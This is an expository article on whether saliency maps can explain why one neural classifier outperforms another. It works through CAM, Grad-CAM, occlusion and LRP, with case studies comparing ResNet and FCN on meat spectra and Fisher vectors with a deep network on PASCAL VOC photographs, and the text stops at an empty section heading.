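# Can saliency maps show why one neural classifier is more accurate than another?

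## What explanation maps are and what they would have to show

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, brain scans or spectra into classes, using numerical weights adjusted during training on labelled examples. For each input, it computes a class score, or logit, $S_c$ for every class $c$, then converts the scores into probabilities $P_c$ with the softmax function, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is cat. The classifier's test accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs kept out of training. The accuracy gap between two classifiers is the difference between their test accuracies on the same task.

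Test accuracy doesn't explain why one classifier outperforms another, so researchers often turn to explanation maps, also known as saliency maps. A map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the classifier, and software draws the scores as a heatmap over the input. For example, the more accurate network's heatmap might be bright over a tumour and the other's bright over the skull. The first network may be more accurate because it ignores uninformative regions, but that conclusion depends on several separate claims.

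### Four kinds of map

The input gradient measures how fast a class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear approximation holds, and its slope is the derivative

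$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three channels. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

A pixel's contribution to a classifier's score is different from the score's sensitivity to that pixel. Suppose a two-pixel image has the score $S = 3x_1 - 0.5x_2$. A gradient map showing absolute values is (3, 0.5) for every image. If the first pixel is black ($x_1 = 0$) and the second has the value 4, the whole score of −2 comes from the second pixel, yet the first is six times brighter on the map. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, −2), which adds up to the score. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*,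 draws both kinds of map for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and they look quite different.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works near the output instead. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter in the last such layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording where its pattern occurs. In some networks a step called global average pooling then reduces each feature map to a single number, and the class score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, apply the weights before the pooling:

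$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at one grid position and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. Suppose there are two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second (0, 3) and (0, 0), and their weights are 2 and −1. The CAM has rows (2, −3) and (0, 4), and its cells sum to 3, which is the class score. Enlarging the grid to the size of the input gives the heatmap. For a one-dimensional series the same sum runs along the time axis, and Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, used it to find the stretch of a curve, a sharp drop for instance, that most supported a label.

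CAM requires that pooling step directly before the output. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), removes the requirement by computing the weights from gradients. It averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of a feature map $A^k$, and uses the average as that map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

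ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the 2 × 2 example the gradients equal the weights 2 and −1, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except that the one cell that counted against the class changes from −3 to 0 and disappears from the map. Both maps are also as coarse as the last layer. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The map shows how much that probability dropped, $P_c(\text{original}) - P_c(\text{with the square})$. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face changed the answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional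 layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability fell most when the square covered a wheel, so strong activity inside a network does not guarantee influence on its answer.

### Masking tests and their weakness

Each value in an occlusion map measures the effect of an actual change to the input, so the map is itself the result of an experiment. The other three methods calculate their maps from an unaltered image. Researchers check those maps with a masking test, in which they hide or replace a region and measure the change in the trained classifier's output or accuracy.

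Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this into two curves. For the deletion curve, they rank the pixels by their map scores, remove them from the highest score down, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good map produces a steep fall and so a small area under the curve. If the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the area is 0.5 when the fall spans the whole image and 0.05 when it spans only the first tenth of the pixels. For the insertion curve, they add pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a large area is good. They chose the blurred canvas because a classifier might mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain one for a balloon.

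Classifiers learn from whole images, so an image with holes in it may resemble nothing in the training set. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across many images, its answers changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone they were mostly unrelated to the original answers. Blacking out the patches that an explanation method ranked highest changed the answers about as fast as blacking out random ones, so in that setting a masking test cannot distinguish a good map from noise.

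A vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of separate patches, can skip the missing patches, and the predictions of the one that Jain and colleagues tested mostly stayed the same. Part of that contrast comes from how the patches were removed, since in the main experiment the other network received black squares in their place and the transformer received nothing. Comparing two classifiers this way raises the same ambiguity. If hiding the background lowers one network's accuracy by two points and the other's by ten, the second may depend more on the background, or it may just handle missing regions less well.

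The choice of replacement seems to matter more in some studies than in others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that, on breast MRI scans, changing the replacement changed both the deletion curve for the same map and the ranking of the two best explanation methods. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tried several replacements, including black pixels, blur and noise, and found consistent trends. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it. As a control, Grabska-Barwińska also masks the image using a map that the same method produced for a different image, and counts only the difference between the effects of the two masks. This cancels much of the damage that any mask with that texture would do.

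Another test is to remove the region from the training data and retrain the network, so that images with holes are no longer unfamiliar inputs. This separates the region's importance from the effect of unfamiliarity, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes, though the shape of the hole can still reveal the class. The test also measures a new network rather than the one the map was made for.

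### From two maps to an accuracy gap

The inference from a difference between maps to the reason for an accuracy gap has four steps, and it fails if any one of them fails:

1. Each map is faithful to its own network, meaning that its high-scoring regions are the ones that change the network's output when altered.
2. The two networks' maps are comparable, despite different resolutions, colour scales and methods.
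3. The difference between the maps holds across the dataset and exceeds seed variation, the differences between networks of one architecture trained from different random starting weights.
4. The difference causes the accuracy gap.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with localisation, the overlap between a map and a region that people have marked. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road under it. A faithful map of that network is bright on the road and scores badly against a box drawn around the car. The road is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being the thing to recognise, and a map that missed it would look better but be less faithful. Most maps also explain only a single class score. Elisha and colleagues distinguish the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Explaining an error means answering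 the second kind of question, because a classifier errs when a wrong class outscores the right one. A region that raises both scores equally can be bright on the map without being discriminative, that is, without carrying information about which class is correct.

The second step can fail even when both maps come from the same method. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured what share of each map's total score fell on the object in 1,000 photographs with exact object outlines. For a random map, the share would be 0.18. They found that the apparent difference between two networks depended on the method. With Grad-CAM, the share was 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.27 for EfficientViT-B2, a transformer variant, which would suggest that EfficientViT relies heavily on the background. With VarGrad, which records how much the input gradient varies when one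 adds noise to the image, the shares were 0.58 and 0.57. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the Grad-CAM result to EfficientViT's form of attention, which gives every cell of its final grid access to the whole image, so a cell's position is a poor guide to where its information came from.

Resolution can mislead in the same way. Zhou and colleagues compared the GoogLeNet network with a version they had modified for CAM. The original classified better, leaving the right class out of its top five answers for 11.3% of images, against 13.2% for the modified version. But it was worse at locating objects, with an error rate of 49.3% against 43.0%. They attributed the worse localization to the original's coarser grid, which was 7 × 7 rather than 14 × 14. Scaling also removes information. Stretching every map to run from 0 to 1, as Nishankar and colleagues do, makes a map with scores between 0.1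 and 0.2 look like one with scores between 10 and 20. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares maps from three families of network with human gaze, has to discard all evidence against a class because gaze has no negative values.

The third step requires many images and repeated training. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions of each of six architectures to predict how authentic an image seems to people. Within four of the architectures, the Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.99 between versions. For DenseNet161 the correlation was 0.78, and the brightest 5% of pixels in two of its maps overlapped by only 0.41 (the shared area divided by the combined area). These numbers probably understate seed variation, because all ten versions shared one frozen,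 pretrained network and differed only in a small final part and in the split of the data. A single pair of heatmaps from two fully trained networks cannot measure this variation.

The same experiment bears on the fourth step. Agreement between architectures was generally weak, even where they predicted the ratings about equally well. VGG16 and EfficientNetB3 reached correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the human ratings, but VGG16 relied almost entirely on image quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, its correlation with the authenticity ratings dropped to 0.01, against 0.20 for EfficientNetB3. So two networks can rely on different information and have different maps, yet perform about equally well. Where performance does differ, something else, such as greater depth, may produce both the performance gap and the difference in maps. Establishing a cause requires an intervention.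 If one network scores 90% and another 85% because the weaker one relies on the background, then removing the background from both, in a way both can handle, should narrow the gap. If the gap stays at five points, the explanation was wrong, even if the heatmaps are very different.

Many papers stop well short of this. *PolypVision* (2026) uses Grad-CAM maps of colonoscopy images to report that its classifier concentrates on the polyp when it is right, while in errors its attention is "dispersed over non-lesion areas". It offers this as guidance for improving the model. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) is more careful. It describes how two classifiers' maps differ on one face and warns against treating the map as a verified marker of manipulation.

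Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, makes the strongest claim. Kumar trained very small networks to tell handwritten 4s from 9s and drew a map for a 4 that a network with 24 hidden units had misclassified as a 9. The map was dark along the horizontal bar that distinguishes the two digits, and Kumar calls this "direct visual evidence" that the error comes from a failure to use the right feature. But this is a single digit's map, read by eye, and the dark bar is also compatible with a faintly drawn bar or an unfaithful map. In the same study, Kumar masked a 7 × 7 patch of each digit at random positions, which measures how well the networks tolerate damage in general. Kumar could have tested whether the network depends on the bar by placing that patch over the bar of correctly classified 4s and counting how many became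 9s, compared with patches elsewhere.

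## A residual network against a plain convolutional network on food spectra

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, trained nine kinds of neural network on 97 datasets, ten times each from different random starting weights. On the 85 datasets that track a single quantity, a residual network (ResNet) ranked first on average and a plainer fully convolutional network (FCN) second. On one of these, the Meat dataset, ResNet classified 97% of the test examples correctly and FCN 83%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues drew class activation maps (CAMs) for both networks and concluded that ResNet was more accurate mainly because of its ability to "filter-out non-distinctive regions", which they credited to its residual connections.

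The Meat data are infrared spectra of minced chicken, pork and turkey. Each spectrum is a curve of 448 points, which the networks treat as a time series although its horizontal axis is not time. The Quadram Institute's *Example Datasets for Download* lists 120 spectra from 60 independent samples, each measured twice. The benchmark version has 60 spectra for training and 60 for testing, so accuracies of 97% and 83% correspond to 58 and 50 correct answers, a difference of eight. The published descriptions do not specify whether the two measurements of a sample were kept in the same set. If both were in the test set, the difference of eight could come from as few as four samples. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, a network could score partly by recognising a sample it had trained on.

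### The two networks

FCN has three convolutional layers. The first has 128 filters that each span 8 neighbouring points, the second has 256 filters spanning 5, and the third has 128 filters spanning 3. Each layer rescales its outputs with batch normalisation and then applies ReLU. The layers don't shorten the series, so the last one still has a value for each of the 448 positions. Like ResNet, FCN ends with the global average pooling that CAM requires.

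ResNet stacks three blocks, each with its own layers of filters spanning 8, 5 and 3 points, which makes nine convolutional layers. Around each block runs a shortcut, or residual connection, that adds the block's input $x$ to the output $h_3$ of its third layer:

$$y = h_3 + x, \qquad \hat{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(y).$$

During training, the error signal can travel back through many layers along the shortcuts without fading, which makes deep networks easier to train. Wang and colleagues, who introduced both designs for time series, used 64 filters per layer in ResNet's first block and 128 in the other two. With their filter settings, ResNet has about 490,000 filter weights and FCN about 263,000.

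The networks also differ in how much of the spectrum each position in the last layer depends on. In FCN, a filter in the first layer covers 8 points, the second layer adds 4 and the third adds 2, for a window of 14 points, or 3% of the spectrum. Each ResNet block widens the window by 13 points, so three blocks produce a window of 40 points, or 9% of the spectrum.

### Similar maps on GunPoint, different maps on Meat

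Ismail Fawaz and colleagues began with GunPoint, a dataset on which both networks are almost perfect, to check whether they reach their answers for the same reasons. Each series records the horizontal position of an actor's right hand. In one class the actor draws a replica gun from a holster, aims it for a second and puts it back, and in the other the actor points a finger. The two networks' maps looked alike, with blue, meaning almost no contribution, on the flat stretch where the hand is held out, and red on the steep stretches where it moves. An earlier method that searches for distinctive short segments had also identified one of those steep stretches, the lowering of the arm, as the most useful part of the curve.

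FCN has no residual connections, yet its GunPoint maps were blue on the plateau. If blue means that a network has filtered a region out, a plain convolutional network can filter regions out too. Residual connections could at most make filtering easier or more reliable on some data.

On Meat, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that ResNet's maps had more dark red and dark blue, while FCN's had more of the colours in between. They took this as a sign that ResNet separates useful from useless regions with more confidence, which "probably explains" its higher accuracy. They also noticed a bump towards the right-hand end of the spectrum that was red in FCN's maps for both pork and turkey but blue in ResNet's. They judged the bump uninformative because the spectra of both meats have it.

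The colours are weak evidence. Doubling all the weights in a network's final layer doubles every value in its CAMs without changing any predicted class, so a map can become more intense while accuracy stays the same, unless software rescales the maps. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also smoothed the maps for display, which makes it harder to judge by eye which network's map is smoother. The claim about the bump is more specific and can be checked with arithmetic.

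### A bright region that cancels out

CAM splits each class score exactly over the positions of the last layer, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the input. But a classifier's decision depends on the differences between class scores. Suppose FCN receives a pork spectrum, and the bump and the rest of the spectrum contribute these invented amounts:

| | Chicken | Pork | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
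| Bump | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rest of the spectrum | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class score | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The bump supplies five of pork's seven points, so it dominates the pork map, and it dominates the turkey map as well. But it adds 5 to both scores, so a bump like this can't make FCN confuse the two meats, however red it is on the maps. Without the bump's contributions, the scores would be 2, 2 and 1, and pork would still be 2.7 times as probable as turkey.

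The bump does help to rule out chicken. Without it, chicken and pork would each have a probability of 0.42. We would expect a region that helps rule out one of three classes to be red for the other two. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared the bump only between pork and turkey.

The same decision can also produce very different maps. Subtracting 5 from every entry in the bump's row changes it to −4, 0 and 0. The class scores become −2, 2 and 1, but the probabilities don't change, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The bump now contributes nothing to the pork and turkey scores, so their maps would show it as blue. One network can use the bump to rule out chicken by raising the pork and turkey scores, and another by lowering the chicken score. The first would appear to rely on the bump and the second to filter it out, although both use it in the same way.

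This freedom exists in any network with a softmax output. Adding the same number $v_k$ to every class's weight for filter $k$ adds the same curve, $\sum_k v_k A_k(t)$, to every class's map, where $A_k(t)$ is the filter's output at position $t$, but doesn't change the probabilities for any input. Neither FCN nor ResNet was trained with a penalty on large weights, which would have favoured one of these equivalent sets of weights over the others. Real networks may not differ as much as the two in the example, but a map for a single class isn't enough to rule out a difference that large.

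A map of the difference between two classes removes the ambiguity. Leaving out constants,

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{pork}}}{P_{\text{turkey}}} = S_{\text{pork}} - S_{\text{turkey}} = \sum_t \big[M_{\text{pork}}(t) - M_{\text{turkey}}(t)\big],$$

where $M(t)$ is the class's CAM at position $t$. In the example the difference is 0 at the bump and 1 elsewhere. The bump would cause an error if it added, say, 6.5 to turkey's score instead of 5, making the totals 7 for pork and 7.5 for turkey. On two separate heatmaps, 5 and 6.5 might both be red. The difference map would show −1.5 at the bump, and drawing it for the pork and turkey spectra that FCN gets wrong would show whether the bump is to blame.

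### What a position in the map can draw on

The exact split applies to positions in the last layer, each of which has already combined information from its neighbours. A red value can come from a feature up to about 7 points away in FCN's map and up to about 20 points away in ResNet's. ResNet could therefore detect the bump but show red beside it, leaving the bump itself blue. This affects the first two of the four steps from maps to an explanation of the accuracy gap, because ResNet's map may not be faithful at the bump, and the same colour at the same position doesn't mean the same thing in both networks.

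One could test this by masking the bump, replacing it in every test spectrum with the average bump from the training set. This keeps the curve realistic but removes the differences between bumps. If ResNet ignores the bump, its accuracy should hardly change. If the bump misleads FCN, FCN's accuracy should rise towards ResNet's. If both networks lose accuracy, both were using the bump and it was informative.

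### Whether the bump is uninformative

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues judged the bump "by visually investigating" the curves. Both meats have a bump, but its height, width or exact position could still differ between them. On GunPoint they applied a looser standard. The actor raises and lowers an arm in both classes, but they counted those movements as discriminative because both networks' maps were red there.

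Training a classifier on the bump alone would be a direct check. The classifier would be trained on only that window of the pork and turkey training spectra, then tested on the same window of the 40 test spectra for those two meats. If the window contains no information, the classifier should get about 20 right. A score of 27 or more would be unlikely to be chance, provided that the test spectra are independent. A score near 20 would be less conclusive, because a network trained on so few spectra might miss a small but real difference.

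The bump could also carry information only in combination with something else, such as its height relative to another peak. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, showed how this can happen by planting short patterns in series that record several quantities, called dimensions, at once. In one type of dataset, both classes contain the patterns, but they occur at different times in one class, while in the other class two of them occur at the same time in two dimensions. Someone examining the patterns one by one might call them uninformative, even though their timing is the only thing that separates the classes. With ten dimensions, a ResNet that Boniol and colleagues had adapted to compare dimensions classified these series perfectly, while a version that processed each dimension separately scored 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

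A meat spectrum has only one dimension, but a classifier that sees only the bump would likewise miss a relation between the bump and another part of the curve. To cover that case, one could replace the bump with the same average curve in all training and test spectra and retrain both networks. If accuracy falls, the bump was informative, either alone or in combination with other parts of the curve.

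### Maps scored against planted patterns

Because Boniol and colleagues planted the patterns themselves, they could also measure how well a map finds them. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every planted point above every other point. One of their simpler datasets has ten dimensions, and only one class contains the patterns, which are taken from measurements of stars' brightness. Four networks all reached 100% accuracy on this dataset, but their maps scored 0.92, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.21. A random map would score 0.02, because the patterns fill only a tiny part of the data.

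So equally accurate networks can have maps of very different quality. The map that scored 0.92 came from the network that processes dimensions separately, which suits these data because each pattern occurs in a single dimension. Ordinary CAM with an ordinary ResNet scored 0.07, largely because CAM assigns one value to each moment and can't distinguish between dimensions. That score isn't evidence that CAM fails on a single curve like a meat spectrum.

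Across all their synthetic datasets, Boniol and colleagues found that less accurate networks tended to have maps that located the patterns less well. FCN's more diffuse maps on Meat could therefore show why it is less accurate, or they could be what the maps of a less accurate network usually look like, whatever the reason for its errors. Comparing the maps of two networks with different accuracies can't separate these possibilities.

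### Ten runs on Meat

The third step is to check that the difference between the maps exceeds seed variation. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published the averages of their ten runs in their code repository, *dl-4-tsc*. On Meat, FCN averaged 85.3% (standard deviation 6.9 points), slightly more than the 83% in the review, and ResNet averaged 96.8% (standard deviation 2.5 points). The difference is 11.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, so the accuracy gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in starting weights. The size of the gap on new meat samples is less certain because the test set has only 60 spectra.

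However, a single trained FCN is weak evidence about FCNs in general on this dataset. In the repository's file of individual runs, *results-uea.csv*, FCN's accuracy is 81.7% in the first run and 91.7% in the second, which are 15 and 5 points below ResNet's average. The review does not state which run its maps come from.

One could also use these ten FCNs to test the explanation without changing the architecture. None of them has residual connections, and all trained on the same spectra, yet their accuracies vary a lot. If relying on the bump makes FCN less accurate, the more accurate runs should rely on it less. The test would be to measure how much the bump contributes to the difference between pork and turkey in each network, and compare that with the network's errors. With only ten networks the comparison would be rough, but it would be better evidence than two sets of saliency maps.

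### How much maps change when a network is retrained

Re Depaolini and Hasson's nearly identical maps came from networks that shared one frozen, pretrained part. Studies that retrained more of the network found larger differences. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained copies of the same network with different random seeds, different orders of the training data or different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They made maps with SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature adds to the output when combined with various sets of the others, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

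To compare two copies, they trained a simple classifier to tell which copy a map came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two copies is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|,$$

averaged over all pairs. When the classifier can only guess, $M = 0.5$ and $C = 1$. When it is always right, $C = 0$. For a network that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. For a ResNet on handwritten digits it was 0 with SHAP, although the copies' accuracies differed by only a fraction of a point. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training has a single best solution, reached 0.94.

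These numbers can exaggerate the differences between maps. A copy whose maps were slightly but reliably brighter in one corner could have a consistency of 0 with another copy, even if the same regions stood out in both. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because it detects small changes. The maps for their example X-rays differed over the heart and lungs as well as in the background, so some of the variation affected medically important regions. They attributed the variation to the networks rather than the map methods, partly because consistency correlated only weakly with two measures of how well the maps represent the network.

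Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can have different gradient maps even when they predict the same class for every input. For any two-class classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except close to the boundary between the classes.

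A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose the correct class depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive. Let the classifier's score be $\sin(x_2) + 2$ when $x_1$ is clearly positive and $\sin(x_2) - 2$ when it is clearly negative, with a steep transition in between. Away from the transition, the score always has the right sign because $|\sin(x_2)|$ never exceeds 1, but its gradient is $(0, \cos x_2)$. A gradient map therefore highlights the irrelevant feature $x_2$ and assigns zero to $x_1$, which determines the class.

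The theorem shows what is possible and concerns gradients rather than CAM, but Black and colleagues also found large differences in practice. On a dataset of German credit applications, networks with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features on average. Across seven datasets, using an ensemble instead of a single network roughly doubled the agreement between maps on the study's main measures. For Meat, this suggests comparing the average of ten FCN maps with the average of ten ResNet maps, using the difference between two classes so that the freedom in CAM doesn't affect the result.

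### Whether residual connections cause the gap

The review contains evidence against the cause it proposes for ResNet's higher accuracy. TWIESN, a recurrent network with no convolutions or residual blocks, averaged 96.8% on Meat, the same as ResNet. It feeds the spectrum point by point into a set of units with fixed random connections. At each point a linear classifier estimates the probability of each class, and the network averages these estimates over the whole curve, giving equal weight to every point, including those on the bump. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tuned three of TWIESN's settings for each dataset, which they didn't do for ResNet. Even so, residual connections aren't necessary for high accuracy on these spectra.

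Two other networks without residual connections also beat FCN on Meat. A network of fully connected layers averaged 89.7%, and Time-CNN, a small network with two convolutional layers and 18 filters, averaged 90.2%. A special ability of ResNet therefore can't fully explain the gap between ResNet and FCN, because it wouldn't explain why FCN does so badly here.

The other food spectra in the archive support Ismail Fawaz and colleagues up to a point. These are the ten-run averages from *dl-4-tsc*, with standard deviations in brackets:

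| Dataset | FCN | ResNet | TWIESN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 85.3 (6.9) | 96.8 (2.5) | 96.8 (2.0) |
| Wine | 58.7 (8.3) | 74.4 (8.5) | 75.9 (9.1) |
| Olive oil | 72.3 (16.6) | 83.0 (8.5) | 79.0 (6.1) |
| Beef | 69.7 (4.0) | 75.3 (4.2) | 53.7 (14.9) |
| Ham | 71.8 (1.4) | 75.7 (2.7) | 72.3 (6.3) |
| Strawberry | 97.2 (0.3) | 98.1 (0.4) | 89.5 (2.0) |
| Coffee | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 97.1 (2.8) |

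ResNet is more accurate than FCN on six of the seven datasets and equally accurate on coffee, so something about it probably helps with spectra. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made a different kind of picture for Wine by projecting onto a plane the 128 averages that each network's final layer uses to classify a spectrum. ResNet's two classes overlapped less than FCN's. But the final layer separates the classes using those same 128 numbers, so the picture mostly shows the accuracy gap again.

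The ranking was reversed on electrocardiograms, where FCN beat ResNet on five of the archive's seven datasets, tied on one and lost on one. The five wins were by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues acknowledge that seven datasets are too few for a firm rule. Still, if residual connections generally helped a network ignore uninformative stretches of a signal, they should help with heartbeats too. Wang and colleagues' earlier results also favoured FCN, which had the lowest error of 11 methods on 18 of 44 datasets, compared with 8 for ResNet.

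Ismail Fawaz and colleagues propose that shortcuts help by letting the network "skip unnecessary convolutions", but skipping a convolution doesn't skip any part of the input. A shortcut adds a block's input to its output at every position, so it carries the bump forward along with everything else. To suppress the bump, the filters and ReLU still have to produce low values there, and FCN also has filters and ReLU.

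Elsewhere in the review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute ResNet's success to its depth. They add that more layers let a network detect longer patterns even with short filters, and that shortcut connections make training easier. Any of these could explain the gap on Meat. FCN's results vary almost three times as much as ResNet's across the ten runs, which fits easier training particularly well. If that is the explanation, residual connections would matter, but for a reason unrelated to uninformative regions.

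Another result in the review shows that an architectural explanation can be wrong. On DiatomSizeReduction, which has only 16 training examples, FCN and ResNet scored about 30% and Time-CNN scored 95%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to Time-CNN's small number of filters, because FCN's 512 filters make it prone to overfitting. But Wang and colleagues had reported 93% for both FCN and ResNet on the same dataset, so something other than the number of filters, perhaps a detail of the training procedure, must account for most of the gap.

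The simplest way to isolate the effect of the residual connections on Meat is to compare ResNet with the same nine layers without shortcuts, training each network ten times. If accuracy stays near 97% without the shortcuts, they aren't the reason for the gap. If accuracy falls, the masking test on the bump would still have to show that the network without shortcuts relies more on the bump and that this reliance causes its extra errors. A second comparison would give FCN filters of 15, 14 and 13 points, which widens its window to 40 points without adding layers or shortcuts. If that closes most of the gap, ResNet's advantage probably comes from using more of the spectrum at once.

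## Fisher vectors against a deep network on photographs

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used saliency maps to compare a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that uses statistics of small image patches. The benchmark was PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. From the maps, the researchers concluded that the network recognised sheep better because it modelled their shape, and that the Fisher classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of some photographs. The explanation for the accuracy gap on Meat rested on maps alone, but this group later tested its claim about the tag, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

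### The two classifiers and their scores

A Fisher vector summarises an image by how its patches differ from typical ones. The method takes thousands of overlapping patches, 16 to 40 pixels wide, and describes each by the directions of its edges, compressed to 80 numbers. A statistical model of the training images provides 256 typical patches, each with a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. For each typical patch $k$, the method averages $\gamma_k(l)\,(l-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$ over all patches $l$ in the image, where $\gamma_k(l)$ is the degree to which patch $l$ is assigned to typical patch $k$. It also computes a similar average of squared deviations. It then repeats both calculations for three strips and four quarters of the image, which brings the total to about 330,000 numbers. A linear classifier for each kind of object computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Averaging discards the arrangement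 of the patches within each area, so the classifier has little information about an object's overall outline.

The deep network was CaffeNet, a slightly modified version of AlexNet. It had already been trained to sort over a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and Bach and colleagues trained it further on photographs from PASCAL VOC.

Both classifiers compute a separate yes-or-no score for each kind of object, because one photograph can contain several. This removes the ambiguity that softmax created for the meat spectra, where a region could raise two competing scores equally. Average precision (AP) measures how well the scores for, say, sheep rank the photographs that contain a sheep above the others. At each sheep photograph in the ranking, one computes the share of photographs so far that contain a sheep, and AP is roughly the average of these shares. With two sheep photographs,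 at ranks 1 and 4, AP is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%. Bach and colleagues reported these values, in per cent:

| | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0 | 72.1 |

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues drew their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a classifier's score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$, called its relevance. Under the conservation rule, no relevance appears or disappears on the way down, so the pixels' shares add up to the score:

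$$f(x) = \sum_p R_p.$$

In the basic version, each unit $j$ divides its relevance in proportion to what each input $i$ contributed to it. The contribution is the input's value times its weight, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, A and B, whose relevances of 4 and 3 add up to a score of 7. The first input contributed 3 to A and −2 to B, and the second contributed 1 to A and 8 to B, for totals of 4 and 6. The first input receives 3/4 of A's relevance and −2/6 of B's, which is 3 − 1 = 2. The second receives 1/4 of A's and 8/6 of B's, which is 1 + 4 = 5. The inputs' relevances also add up to 7.

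When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a constant ε to the size of the denominator, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved. With ε = 1, the shares of B's relevance would add up to 2.6 instead of 3. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With the usual settings (α = 2, β = 1), the inputs that raised B share twice its relevance, and those that lowered it share −1 times its relevance. The second input would receive 6 from B instead of 4, and the first −3 instead of −1.

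So one classifier can have several LRP maps, depending on the rule. For the Fisher classifier, Bach and colleagues used the ε-rule with ε = 100 because it gave the best maps in a masking test, even though it breaks conservation. For the network they tried both rules, and the 2019 study used the αβ-rule throughout. In its last step, LRP follows the network's connections down to small groups of pixels, but for the Fisher classifier it spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the whole patch. A Fisher map can't show a thin outline, even if the patches along the outline determined the classification. These differences weaken the second of the four steps, that the maps are comparable.

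### Relevance inside and outside the object

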